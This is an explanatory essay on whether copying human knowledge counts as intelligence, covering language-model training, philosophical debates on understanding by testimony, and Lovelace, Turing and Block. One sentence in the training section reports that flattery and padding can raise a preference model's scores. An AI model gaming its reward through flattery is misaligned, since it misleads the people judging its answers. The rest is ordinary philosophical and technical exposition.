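# Imitation, learning from others and original understanding: whether copying human knowledge counts as intelligence

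## What the question asks

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a person or machine that reproduces what others know is intelligent for doing so, and about how learning something differs from understanding it. For most of its history, the dispute was about pupils and readers. It became a practical matter when companies began building language models, programs that learn to predict human writing and then answer questions, write software and operate other programs.

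This example uses three pupils and one theorem, that there is no largest prime number. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Euclid's proof starts from any finite list of primes. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a number that some prime must divide. That prime cannot be on the list, because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So every finite list of primes is missing at least one.

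Ana knows this proof by heart and recites it correctly. Ben has read the same page, and when the teacher erases the remark about the remainder, he supplies the missing reason. She asks him whether adding 2 instead of 1 would also have worked. He sees that it would not, because the list 2 and 3 would give 6 + 2 = 8, whose only prime factor is already on the list. Cara proves the theorem in a way nobody showed her. She notices that neighbouring whole numbers share no prime factor, so a number times its neighbour always has more distinct prime factors than the number alone. Starting from 2, she gets 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 7 = 42, then 42 × 43 = 1,806. Each result has a prime factor that the previous number lacked, and she can repeat the step forever.

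People who argue about copying often treat three questions as one. Is Ana's recital intelligent in itself? Can copying a proof help her learn to explain, as Ben can, why each line is there? And can someone who starts by copying produce something that was in none of the sources, as Cara did?

These questions can have different answers. A teacher may think that Ana has shown only a good memory, and still make the whole class learn proofs by heart in the belief that understanding follows. Someone who altered Euclid's proof at random and tested every version with a reliable checker might eventually find a valid new proof without understanding any of it. Cara's proof was new to her but not to the world, since mathematicians already knew it. People can confuse these two senses of "new" when they claim that a machine has discovered something.

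### The terms

Imitation means behaving in a way because it matches what another did or would do in that situation. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly. According to the entry on imitation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers now use it only for copying the form of a body movement, as when a girl sees her father pick up a block with his whole hand and then uses the same grip. If she copied only the result, picking up the block with whatever grip came naturally, they would call it emulation.

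Under either usage, the girl imitates only if she uses the grip because she saw it. She may instead have found it by chance, or the block may allow no other. Experimenters therefore show a child one grip on some trials and a different grip on others, and check whether her own grip changes with what she saw. A teacher who suspects students of copying a proof could similarly hand out two versions that differ in a trivial detail, and check whether each student's homework repeats the detail from the version they received.

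Social learning is learning from others' behaviour, products or words, and imitation is one kind of it. Scholars disagree about what counts as social learning. *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread of Alternative Foraging Techniques*, a study of vervet monkeys, defines it to include learning from another animal's products, so learning from a book would qualify. *Learning from others is good, with others is better*, a paper on human learning, counts memorising events from a history book as learning alone. The wider definition suits a discussion of language models better, because they learn largely from text that people wrote.

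Individual learning is finding something out by one's own trial, observation or reasoning. Most cases combine it with learning from others. Cara did her own reasoning, but she used numbers, primes and an idea of proof that she had learned at school.

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean coming to believe something because someone said or wrote it. It differs from imitation, which produces behaviour rather than belief. Someone who recites Euclid in a language she does not speak is imitating, but she has not taken anyone's word for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists among the open questions whether testimony can generate knowledge or only pass it on.

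Understanding is grasping how facts depend on one another, so that one can explain them and handle changed cases. Knowing a fact requires less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why. It also gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines, and so can make sense of an engine that is new to them and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Feeling that one understands is poor evidence, since many people are confident that they know how the pedals drive a bicycle and then explain it wrongly. Ben's repair of the damaged proof is better evidence that he understands it than his saying that he follows it.

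"Intelligence" has at least three meanings here. Some people mean performing well at tasks that seem to require thought. Others mean the ability to achieve goals. Still others mean efficiency in acquiring new skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, proposes this third meaning and treats skill as only the output of intelligence. If intelligence is performance, Ana deserves some credit for her recital. By Chollet's definition, we can't give her any until we know whether she needed ten minutes or a year to learn it, and what she knew beforehand.

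### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of mostly human text. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *RLP* (2025), a paper on pretraining methods, traces this objective to 1951 work by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

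The penalty for a single prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Italy is" and the next token is "Rome". If the model gave "Rome" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gave "Rome" only 0.01, the penalty is −ln 0.01, about 4.61, which is more than six times as much. Certainty in the right token would cost nothing. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, makes the changes and moves on to more text. Over a text of T tokens, the quantity that it tries to lower is the average

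L = −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions.

Pretraining is a form of imitation because the model's target is what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose 30 out of every 100 writers finish a sentence with a popular mistake and 70 with the truth, and nothing earlier in the text shows which kind of writer this one is. The model's average penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when it gives the mistake a probability of 0.3. If it gave the mistake a probability of only 0.01, it would be nearer the truth, but its average penalty would be about 1.39.

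To produce text, the software running the model chooses each token using the model's probabilities, a step called sampling. It can always take the most likely token or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature allows choices between these two extremes. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares each number and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which favours the most likely token more strongly. The chosen token joins the text, and the model predicts again. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) attributes some of the blandness people notice in these systems to cautious sampling settings and to training for an agreeable tone. The learned probabilities include rare continuations as well as common ones.

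A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that such a model may respond to a question about the capital of Italy with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text. Developers therefore continue with supervised learning, training the model on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable response for it to produce. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective as the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards it. The model is still learning by imitation, but from better-chosen examples.

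In reinforcement learning, a model produces a whole answer, a procedure gives it a score (the reward), and training makes answers that scored well more likely. Nobody has to show the model the steps. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes two common sources of reward. The first is a separate network that learns people's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of answers and scores answers accordingly. *What Broke & Why* warns that flattery and padding can raise the scores such a network gives. The second is a verifier, which uses a fixed rule to compare the answer with a reference answer or runs the tests that a piece of code should pass.

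Suppose that in one round of training a model tries a problem eight times and a verifier passes two of the attempts, scoring them 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.25. In group relative policy optimization, a widely used method, training raises the probability of the two attempts that beat the average and lowers that of the other six. If all eight had failed, their scores would be the same and the model would learn nothing from them. An older method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is simpler. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes it as discarding every attempt with a reward of 0 and training the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token penalty. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, applied to text that the model wrote and the verifier passed.

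Tools turn the model's text into actions. When the model writes a command, such as a database query or a line of code, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored at most 0.44.

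In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), the commands move a robot. A small existing model, Qwen3.5-4B, receives a task and camera images, reasons, writes code, and receives the results before writing more. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 45 task instances, without demonstrations. In each round, they drew 16 of these instances and had the model attempt each one 8 times. The model still relied on its earlier training, and its code called ready-made routines for moving the arm.

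### What "it only imitates" describes

Leading models in use in 2026 were trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also mentions changes to the model's pretraining data. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 5 was trained further and fine-tuned after pretraining, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning.

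"It only imitates" is therefore a fair description of pretraining, but applying it to the finished system requires an argument. According to Lin, calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the objective of pretraining with the system people use, which has had later training and has tools. Some evidence suggests that the later training moves models away from their human sources. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report such a result in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that training after pretraining makes sufficiently large models better at distinguishing when they are acting as the assistant from when they are merely taking in text. Supervised learning and a form of preference tuning were enough to produce this effect, so reinforcement learning cannot be its only cause.

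The argument can still be made, because people choose the tasks, human preferences supply many of the rewards, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally. The source of the reward matters more than whether the method is called reinforcement learning. A reward can come from agreement with what somebody wrote or from a check on whether the output works. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, for example, uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for matching the next passage of existing text, which is imitation by another algorithm.

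### The positions

An old view in philosophy holds that people understand what they take from others only once they have reasoned it through themselves. Some philosophers of mind maintain that intelligence depends partly on how behaviour is produced, so two systems could give identical answers and only one of them be intelligent. Many AI researchers count a system as intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals in the world. Some psychologists and social scientists class language models with writing, print and libraries, as cultural technologies that store and pass on what people know but don't think. Researchers who study cultural evolution see copying as the foundation of human intelligence, because no one could work out alone what a society hands down. Several people who build language models argue that predicting human writing well enough requires knowing what the writers know.

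## The view that what is learned from others is not yet understood

### Plato, Locke and Kant

This view goes back at least to Plato, in the fourth century BC. In the *Meno*, Socrates imagines two men leading travellers to the town of Larissa. One knows the road because he has been there, while the other has never gone that way but has the right opinion about it. Both groups arrive, and Socrates admits that a true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno asks why people value knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures would run away unless they were tied down. A person ties down a true opinion by working out why it is true, and only then has knowledge.

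This passage doesn't rule out learning from a teacher. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates questions an enslaved boy about how to double the area of a square. The boy guesses wrongly twice before he sees that the diagonal of the old square must be the side of the new one. Socrates says that the boy's opinions are still like a dream, and that he will have knowledge once someone has asked him about the same things many times and in different ways. The boy needs other people to question him, but he can't gain knowledge just by taking their word.

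Plato judges hearsay more harshly in the *Theaetetus*. A jury hears speeches about a crime that only an eyewitness could know about, and it reaches the correct verdict. Socrates says that the jurors have judged truly but without *epistēmē*. According to Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony*, some scholars translate this Greek word as "knowledge", but many prefer "understanding". The jurors' problem, unlike the untravelled guide's, is that they did not see the event. But someone who saw a man run off with a purse might still have no idea why he took it.

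A third complaint, in the *Phaedrus*, is about books. Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king answers that readers will take in a great deal without being taught, and will seem to know much while knowing almost nothing. Socrates adds that a reader who asks a text a question only gets the same words again.

In Book I of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke attacks the doctrine of innate principles, partly because it lets teachers hand down opinions that their pupils never examine. Other people's opinions floating in our brains, he writes, make us "not one jot the more knowing", even if they happen to be true. He thinks we might as well hope to see with other people's eyes as to know things through their understanding. He compares borrowed learning to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's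 hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to use it.

Later in the *Essay*, Locke describes a man who knows that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles because he follows the demonstration. Another man hears the theorem from a mathematician he trusts, and merely believes it. By this standard people know very little. For example, nobody would know their own date of birth, because nobody remembers being born.

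Immanuel Kant offered a way to tell the two kinds of learner apart in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he contrasts knowledge from what is given with knowledge from principles. His example is a pupil who has learned the whole system of Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the generation before. The pupil knows every principle, definition and proof by heart, but if someone disputes one of the definitions, he doesn't know where to find another. Kant says he has formed his mind on another man's reason, and calls him a plaster cast of a living human being. This criticism would apply even if Wolff had made no mistakes, because the same propositions could be knowledge from principles in the teacher and knowledge from what is given in the pupil.

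Kant made an exception for mathematics, where he thought a learner has to draw on the same principles of reason as the teacher. He would presumably have said that Ana, who recites Euclid's proof without following it, has not yet learned any mathematics. Philosophers still treat their own subject much as he did. Gaultier (2025) argues in *The Puzzle of Philosophical Testimony and the Place of Understanding in Philosophy* that people react in a distinctive way when they are simply told a philosophical claim because understanding is central to philosophy.

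In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant opposes genius to imitation. He defines genius as an inborn talent for producing art that follows no existing rule and is good enough to serve others as a model. He says learning is nothing but imitation, so even a great capacity for learning isn't genius. Kant therefore denies that Isaac Newton was a genius. Newton could lay out every step from the first elements of geometry to his discoveries for others to follow, whereas Homer could not have shown anyone how his ideas came together, because he did not know. Kant concludes that the greatest scientific discoverer differs from a hard-working imitator only in degree.

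On Kant's account of genius, a reader who can retrace all of Newton's steps is still an imitator. But unlike the learner Kant compares to a plaster cast, she could defend the definitions. Kant's remarks on genius are therefore about who can originate something, and they leave open whether a learner can fully understand what somebody else originated.

### Whether understanding can pass from speaker to hearer

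Most philosophers now reject Locke's strict view of knowledge. If a friend has read the timetable and says that the train leaves at nine, you can know that it does. The modern dispute is about whether understanding can be passed on in the same way. Hazlett calls those who deny this pessimists about testimonial understanding, and those who affirm it optimists. He observes that pessimists hold an ideal of relying on no one for understanding, though few philosophers still hold that ideal for knowledge.

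A pessimist can agree that teachers help people to understand, because the claim is only that they don't do it in the way the friend passes on the departure time. Hazlett limits the topic to understanding why something happened and understanding a thing or a subject, such as photosynthesis or the Vietnam War. He leaves out moral, aesthetic, religious and mathematical cases, which raise questions of their own.

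Linda Zagzebski, Alison Hills and Duncan Pritchard are the best-known philosophers on the pessimists' side. Zagzebski holds that students must reach understanding with their own minds, and that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce it and hope they do. Hills argues that testimony can justify a belief but cannot provide understanding in the same way. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, disagrees with both but uses a baseball game to show why their view is attractive. A pitcher deliberately throws four balls where the batter can't hit them, which lets the batter walk to first base. An expert explains to a puzzled newcomer that this batter is very good and the next one is weak. The newcomer now has these facts, but he still has to put them together himself.

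### The house fire

Pritchard describes a father whose house has burned down. The father understands how faulty wiring caused the fire, and when his young son asks why it happened, he tells him that faulty wiring caused it. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard thinks the boy clearly does not understand why the house burned down, even if he now knows that the wiring was the cause.

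Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016) contains a test we can apply to the boy. It lists six abilities, which she collectively calls cognitive control. Morita (2024) gives the full list in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. Let p be a fact (here, that the house burned down) and q the reason for it (that the wiring was faulty). According to Hills, if you understand why p, you believe that p and that q is why p, and in the right circumstances you can do all of the following.

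| Ability | How the boy does |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | He follows the sentence "the wiring was faulty". He is lost when someone mentions current or insulation. |
| Explain why p in his own words | He can say "the wires were bad". He has no answer when someone asks how bad wires burn down a house. |
| Conclude from q that p, or that p is likely | He can repeat the link his father stated. He cannot see for himself why a fire should follow. |
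| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | He hears that a neighbour runs a heater off a thin extension lead under a rug, and expects nothing. |
| Given p, name the right explanation | He can do this from memory. |
| Given a similar fact, name the right explanation | Curtains catch fire behind an overloaded socket, and he has nothing to suggest. |

He passes only the fifth test outright. The similar cases are the hardest for him, because he can't reliably answer them by repeating his father's words. Repetition sometimes gives him a right answer by accident, as when another house with faulty wiring burns down. A careful examiner would therefore ask about a house with equally bad wiring but no electricity. The boy would expect a fire there, while someone who understood the first fire would not. Ben's teacher asked him the same kind of question when she changed the 1 in Euclid's proof to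 a 2.

Hazlett doubts that the case shows as much as Pritchard wants. We rely on intuition when we say that the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down, but when we say that he knows why, we rely on a theory that knowing why something happened is just knowing that it happened because of such and such. If we consult intuition for both, we find that the boy might naturally say "I know it was the wiring, but I don't really know why the house burned down." He might equally say that he understands why it burned down but doesn't get how the fire started. Hills thinks that most people find it natural to say that someone knows why but doesn't understand why, which Hazlett says would be interesting to test.

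The doubt about the words "knows why" is fair. It matters less for the six abilities, because the boy lacks most of them whatever we call his condition.

Other philosophers object that knowing a cause already requires the abilities on Hills's list. Emily Sullivan gives the example of a fire started by old 9-volt batteries lying in a cardboard box in a basement. She argues that anyone who knows this was the cause could also conclude that smaller AA batteries would not have started the fire. Morita replies that the owner's daughter can know the cause because a fire marshal tells her and she is right to trust a fire marshal. The ability she uses is picking a reliable informant, which doesn't enable her to work out whether AA batteries would have started the fire.

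Xingming Hu has a stronger example. A child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but she can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu says that the child doesn't even know the cause. Morita agrees, and adds that anyone who has the concept of a cause can answer this question, so the answer shows no understanding of toy cars in particular. Harder questions do separate knowing a cause from understanding it. Alice and Bob both read in a good textbook that ammonia molecules are polar, meaning that their electric charge is lopsided, because they are shaped like a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. If asked what would happen if the molecule were flat, with the nitrogen in the middle of the triangle, Bob can work out that the pulls on the electrons would cancel and the molecule would not be polar. Alice can't, so she knows the cause but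 doesn't understand it as Bob does.

Morita concedes that understanding comes in degrees and that he has no exact rule for how hard the questions must be. He allows that, at the low end, people can often use "knows the cause" and "understands" interchangeably.

### The arguments for pessimism and the replies

Optimists argue that testimony can give people understanding, because it can give them knowledge and understanding is a kind of knowledge. Paulina Sliwa defends the premise that understanding is knowledge. On her view, someone who knows a cause but doesn't understand needs more knowledge, not a special ability. The boy therefore lacks facts, and his father should go on to tell him that a damaged wire can get hot and that hot wires can set fire to wood. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, raises a problem for the tradition going back to Aristotle, which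 treats understanding as systematic knowledge of causes. If understanding is knowledge, the tradition has to explain why so many people feel that each person has to see the point for himself.

Boyd is an optimist but does not rely on this argument, because understanding might be a kind of knowledge that testimony cannot supply. Some philosophers say this of moral knowledge. To settle the question, one has to examine the feature of understanding that is supposed to stop testimony from supplying it. Hazlett examines five candidates.

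The argument from achievement goes like this.

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a person gets by testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. So nobody gets understanding by testimony.

Pritchard supports this view with the story of Jenny, who gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. She then knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. If people must always deserve the credit for what they understand, nobody can get understanding the way Jenny got her directions.

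Both premises can be disputed. Some understanding is not an achievement. Hazlett gives the example of coming home to find a shredded pillow and the dog chewing on a scrap of it. You understand at once why the pillow is shredded. Boyd calls this easy understanding and gives an example involving testimony. Someone tells you that you play the early video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square. If you can make sense of the sentence, you understand how to play.

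Boyd adds that what is easy varies from person to person. A boxer who has spent years fighting right-handed opponents may need to learn only that beating a left-hander is the same, except that she must counter the left hand instead of the right. A beginner would get little from this. Boyd describes the boxer as slotting new information into connections she has already grasped. Likewise, if the father in the house fire example says "faulty wiring" to an electrician, the electrician understands straight away.

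The other premise is weak because accepting testimony can be hard work. According to Hazlett, the hearer must have the concepts needed to form the belief, work out what the speaker is claiming, and judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere. Many laypeople struggle with the first of these when listening to experts. Philosophers disagree about how much judging the speaker demands. Boyd contrasts Robert Audi, who compares a hearer's background beliefs to a trapdoor that stays open unless something triggers it, with Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks the hearer should keep evaluating the speaker throughout.

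To save the argument, a pessimist would need one sense of "achievement" that covers all understanding and no testimony, and the shredded pillow example makes that hard to find. But the replies mostly don't address difficult subjects. Boyd accepts that nobody could come to understand quantum mechanics from being told about it once, and that an expert may only be able to lay the groundwork for a novice. A pessimist could also say that the electrician's training produced the understanding and the father only supplied a fact. Boyd answers that knowledge by testimony also depends on what the hearer brings to it. This is true, and it means that knowledge and understanding differ in degree in these cases.

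A different argument holds that understanding requires the feeling people have when something suddenly makes sense, and that because nobody can transmit a feeling by testimony, nobody can transmit understanding that way either. Hazlett objects that the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Knowing a fact requires having the concepts involved, and nobody can transmit concepts by testimony, yet people transmit knowledge of facts all the time. The hearer may already have some of what she needs to know or understand something, or may gain it as a result of the testimony.

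He also thinks that the feeling results from understanding. A driver pulls out in an old car that lurches and strains, then realises that the parking brake is on. She has her "aha" moment because she has understood. When nothing was puzzling at first, as with the dog and the pillow, there may be no such moment. The feeling is also an unreliable sign of understanding, as people's confidence about bicycle pedals shows.

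The argument from ability is the most serious of the five.

1. Understanding is a kind of ability.
2. Nobody can transmit an ability by testimony.
3. So nobody can transmit understanding by testimony.

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, illustrates the pessimists' view with football. A coach can tell a player exactly how to take a penalty, and the player can follow and believe every word, but he won't be able to score until he leaves the bench and kicks the ball.

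Hazlett accepts the second premise for the sake of argument and denies the first. He argues that someone can explain climate change and predict what various policies would do because she understands it, so her understanding can't consist of those abilities. He doesn't think it's a problem for his view that people sometimes come to understand a thing by explaining it. He compares this to a guest who gropes along the wall of a dark hotel room until he finds the light switch. Once the guest has found it, he knows where it is, and so he can find it again.

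This reply blocks the argument but doesn't show that the boy understands. If the six abilities come from understanding, then someone who lacks them lacks understanding. Hills's list therefore remains a good test of understanding even if Hazlett is right that understanding comes first.

Hazlett also questions Hills's claim that people can gain abilities only by practice. The chef Jacques Pépin explains how to tell when meat is done. The cook touches the tip of the index finger to the thumb and feels the muscle below the thumb, which is then as firm as rare meat. Adding the middle finger gives the firmness of medium rare meat, adding the ring finger medium, and adding the little finger well done. A listener can use the method correctly the first time. The example works because she could already compare the firmness of two things, so Pépin was adding to an ability she had, whereas the penalty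 taker has no such ability to add to. Stephen Grimm, another optimist, accepts that understanding is an ability, so he has to hold that testimony can transmit some abilities.

The fourth argument, from acquaintance, is similar to Plato's jury example. On this view, understanding something means being acquainted with it, as one is with a city after walking its streets. Nobody can become acquainted with Kinshasa by hearing about it, so nobody could understand anything by hearing about it. Hazlett answers that people understand many things they have never met. Parents can understand why there are no ice cream bars left without seeing the children take them, and it's unclear what being acquainted with natural selection would mean. A pessimist might make the weaker claim that understanding must at least rest on acquaintance. Hazlett replies that people often reach an explanation by inference,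 and that where understanding does require seeing something for oneself, knowledge can require it too.

The last argument turns on what a speaker can hand over.

1. The object of understanding is not a proposition.
2. Everything that testimony conveys is a proposition.
3. So testimony cannot convey understanding.

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the wiring was faulty. Zagzebski supports the first premise by saying that a person understands how parts relate to each other and to a whole, and may picture this with maps, diagrams or models instead of sentences. Hazlett doubts that this separates understanding from knowledge. He knows exactly where Traverse City is in Michigan, but he can only convey it by pointing to a spot on his hand, which is shaped like the state's Lower Peninsula.

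His main objection is that the second premise treats testimony too narrowly, as a speaker asserting something and a hearer believing it. People also tell stories that convey a perspective, show each other things, and explain. The film director Alfred Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by comparing a bomb under a table that goes off, which is only a surprise, with one that doesn't. An explanation may include comparisons and questions from both sides, so it is more than a list of assertions.

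A pessimist may say that this is teaching and no longer testimony. Hazlett proposes three marks of testimony: the hearer would give up the attitude if the speaker lost credibility, may refer anyone who asks for evidence to the speaker, and may blame the speaker if the attitude turns out to be mistaken. He argues that understanding sometimes has all three. If a fire investigator explains to me why my house burned down and I later learn that she was an impostor, I will drop the explanation.

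But I may not drop all of it. Once she has explained how a damaged wire heats up and sets fire to the wood beside it, I can see that one step would lead to the next, even if I no longer believe this happened in my house. Ben's grasp of Euclid's proof likewise doesn't depend on who wrote the page. Hazlett himself says the three marks are missing when another person's argument persuades us. So an explanation of a real event has a part that hearers must take on trust and a part they can check by thinking it through.

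### A teacher who does not understand

Malfatti distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding the phenomenon it is about. A historian who understands Ptolemy's theory of the planets perfectly well, but knows it is false, does not understand the motion of the planets through that theory.

Malfatti's main example is Lilith, a science teacher who has to give a seminar on climate change. Lilith privately believes that global warming is natural and not caused by humans, but she thinks it her duty to teach the scientific consensus. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, explains them well, and can answer questions about why the seas are rising and what would happen without people. She understands the theory, but Malfatti argues that she does not understand climate change itself. Some philosophers would say that this is because her beliefs about it are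 false. Others, who think that someone can understand a subject despite having some false beliefs about it, could say that Lilith has no good answer to a rival account she knows is better supported, and no good reason for disagreeing with nearly all the experts.

Lilith's pupils don't know any of this. They question her when something puzzles them, follow her explanations and believe what she tells them. They come to understand both the theory and the phenomenon. Lilith has thus given them an understanding of climate change that she doesn't have.

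One could object that climate scientists earlier in the chain did understand the phenomenon, so the understanding came from them. Critics have made the same objection to a similar case about knowledge. The example works well against the idea that a speaker must understand something before a hearer can understand it through her, but it is weaker evidence against Zagzebski. Lilith answers questions and identifies the mistaken assumptions her pupils need to give up. A pessimist will call that good teaching, which pessimists never denied could help.

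In a later article, *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, Malfatti (2020) rejects three arguments for the pessimists' view that testimony cannot transmit understanding. These are that understanding takes more effort than knowledge by testimony, that it is incompatible with the kind of trust that passes knowledge on, and that nobody can hand over the act of grasping. She concludes that there is no compelling reason to accept pessimism. In *Understanding by Testimony*, Gilbertson (2020) agrees with her conclusion but finds her case incomplete. He strengthens one of the arguments so that it escapes her objection, then argues that it still fails. He thinks the way it fails suggests that if understanding cannot pass from one person to another, trust is not the reason. Unlike Malfatti, he also gives a positive argument that people can transmit understanding, though he thinks a puzzle about such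 transmission remains.

The two sides may be closer than their labels suggest. In *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, Malfatti and Findl argue that a speaker can transmit understanding, but under conditions that differ significantly from those for knowledge. Pessimism, as Hazlett defines it, only denies that understanding and knowledge are transmitted in the same way, so someone could accept both claims.

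### Where a belief came from and what its holder can do

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of where a belief came from with the question of what its holder can do with it. Morita argues that we judge whether someone knows a thing by how she formed the belief, and whether she understands it by which abilities she has gained. Suppose a girl happens to pick the one accurate book on wiring from a shelf of bad ones that look just like it. Many philosophers would deny that she knows what she has read, since she could easily have picked up a false account. According to Boyd, Pritchard and Grimm both hold that this kind of luck is compatible with understanding. If she can now say which houses are in danger, her luck does not seem to matter to whether she understands.

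Locke's objection and the arguments from achievement and acquaintance all concern where a belief came from. They give pessimists little support, because people can understand simple things they did nothing to earn and distant things they never saw. The argument from feeling supports neither side. The argument from ability concerns what the person who holds the belief can do. It gives pessimists some support, because a boy who accepts only the words "faulty wiring" does not yet understand the fire. But Hills's list doesn't specify how a person must acquire the six abilities, so the optimists could still be right. The optimists also have the better reply to the argument about propositions, which works only if testimony means bare assertion.

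Where a person's belief came from does not settle whether he understands it. Kant's pupil of Wolff fails on both questions, which makes it easy to blame his ignorance on his having learned from someone else. But if the boy from the burned house grows up and trains as an electrician, nearly all his beliefs about wiring will come from teachers and manuals, and he will pass all six of Hills's tests. A neighbour who decides on his own that old houses burn because they are old will fail most of them. People can also act successfully without passing such tests, as when they rely on copied practices they cannot explain.

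## The view that it matters how the behaviour is produced

A few unexpected questions will usually distinguish an electrician from someone who has only memorised a manual. Some philosophers think that, in principle, no amount of questioning could establish intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the answers are produced.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The mathematician Ada Lovelace expressed an early version of this idea in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s. The machine, which was never completed, would have followed instructions on punched cards. Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. On this view, whoever wrote the instructions deserves the credit for anything clever in the output.

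Turing (1950) discussed the objection in the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked whether anyone can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles. Cara's proof also grew from what she had learned at school. If her schooling doesn't disqualify her, being trained can't by itself disqualify a machine, though this doesn't show that any machine has originated anything.

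Some critics put the objection differently and said that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he did his calculations in a hurry and guessed wrong about what they would do. He thought the critics assumed that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately sees everything that follows from them. But people can know what a prime number is for years without realising that there is no largest one. Still, surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a roll of the dice can surprise us too.

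Turing's most important reply to Lovelace was about learning. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had seen no evidence that a machine could learn. Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside, so it would be strange to insist that the machine could do only what we know how to order it to do. Language models fit this description fairly well, because their developers write the training procedure but don't choose the individual parameters. Someone who shares Lovelace's doubts today will therefore attribute a model's sentence to the thousands of people who wrote similar ones in its training text, instead of to the programmer.

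Turing also suggested exposing mere recitation through questioning, as teachers already do when they use oral examinations to find out whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering like this, nobody would dismiss it as an "easy contrivance", like a recording of somebody reading a sonnet.

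### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that is in effect a recording but could keep up a conversation. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block begins by strengthening the view he wants to refute. Turing's game depends on judges, and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Other judges might be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because of its mechanical style. Block's improved version of the view therefore leaves out the judge and defines intelligence as the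 capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. A paralysed person who cannot reply still has this capacity, as does someone pretending to be stupid.

Block then describes a machine that has the capacity and no intelligence.

1. The programmers fix the length of the conversation at one hour. People can type only so much in an hour, and there are only so many characters to type, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
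2. A very large team lists every conversation of that length in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they write what one particular person would say. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
3. They store the whole list in the machine.
4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one of them at random and types its next sentence, B.
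5. The interrogator answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

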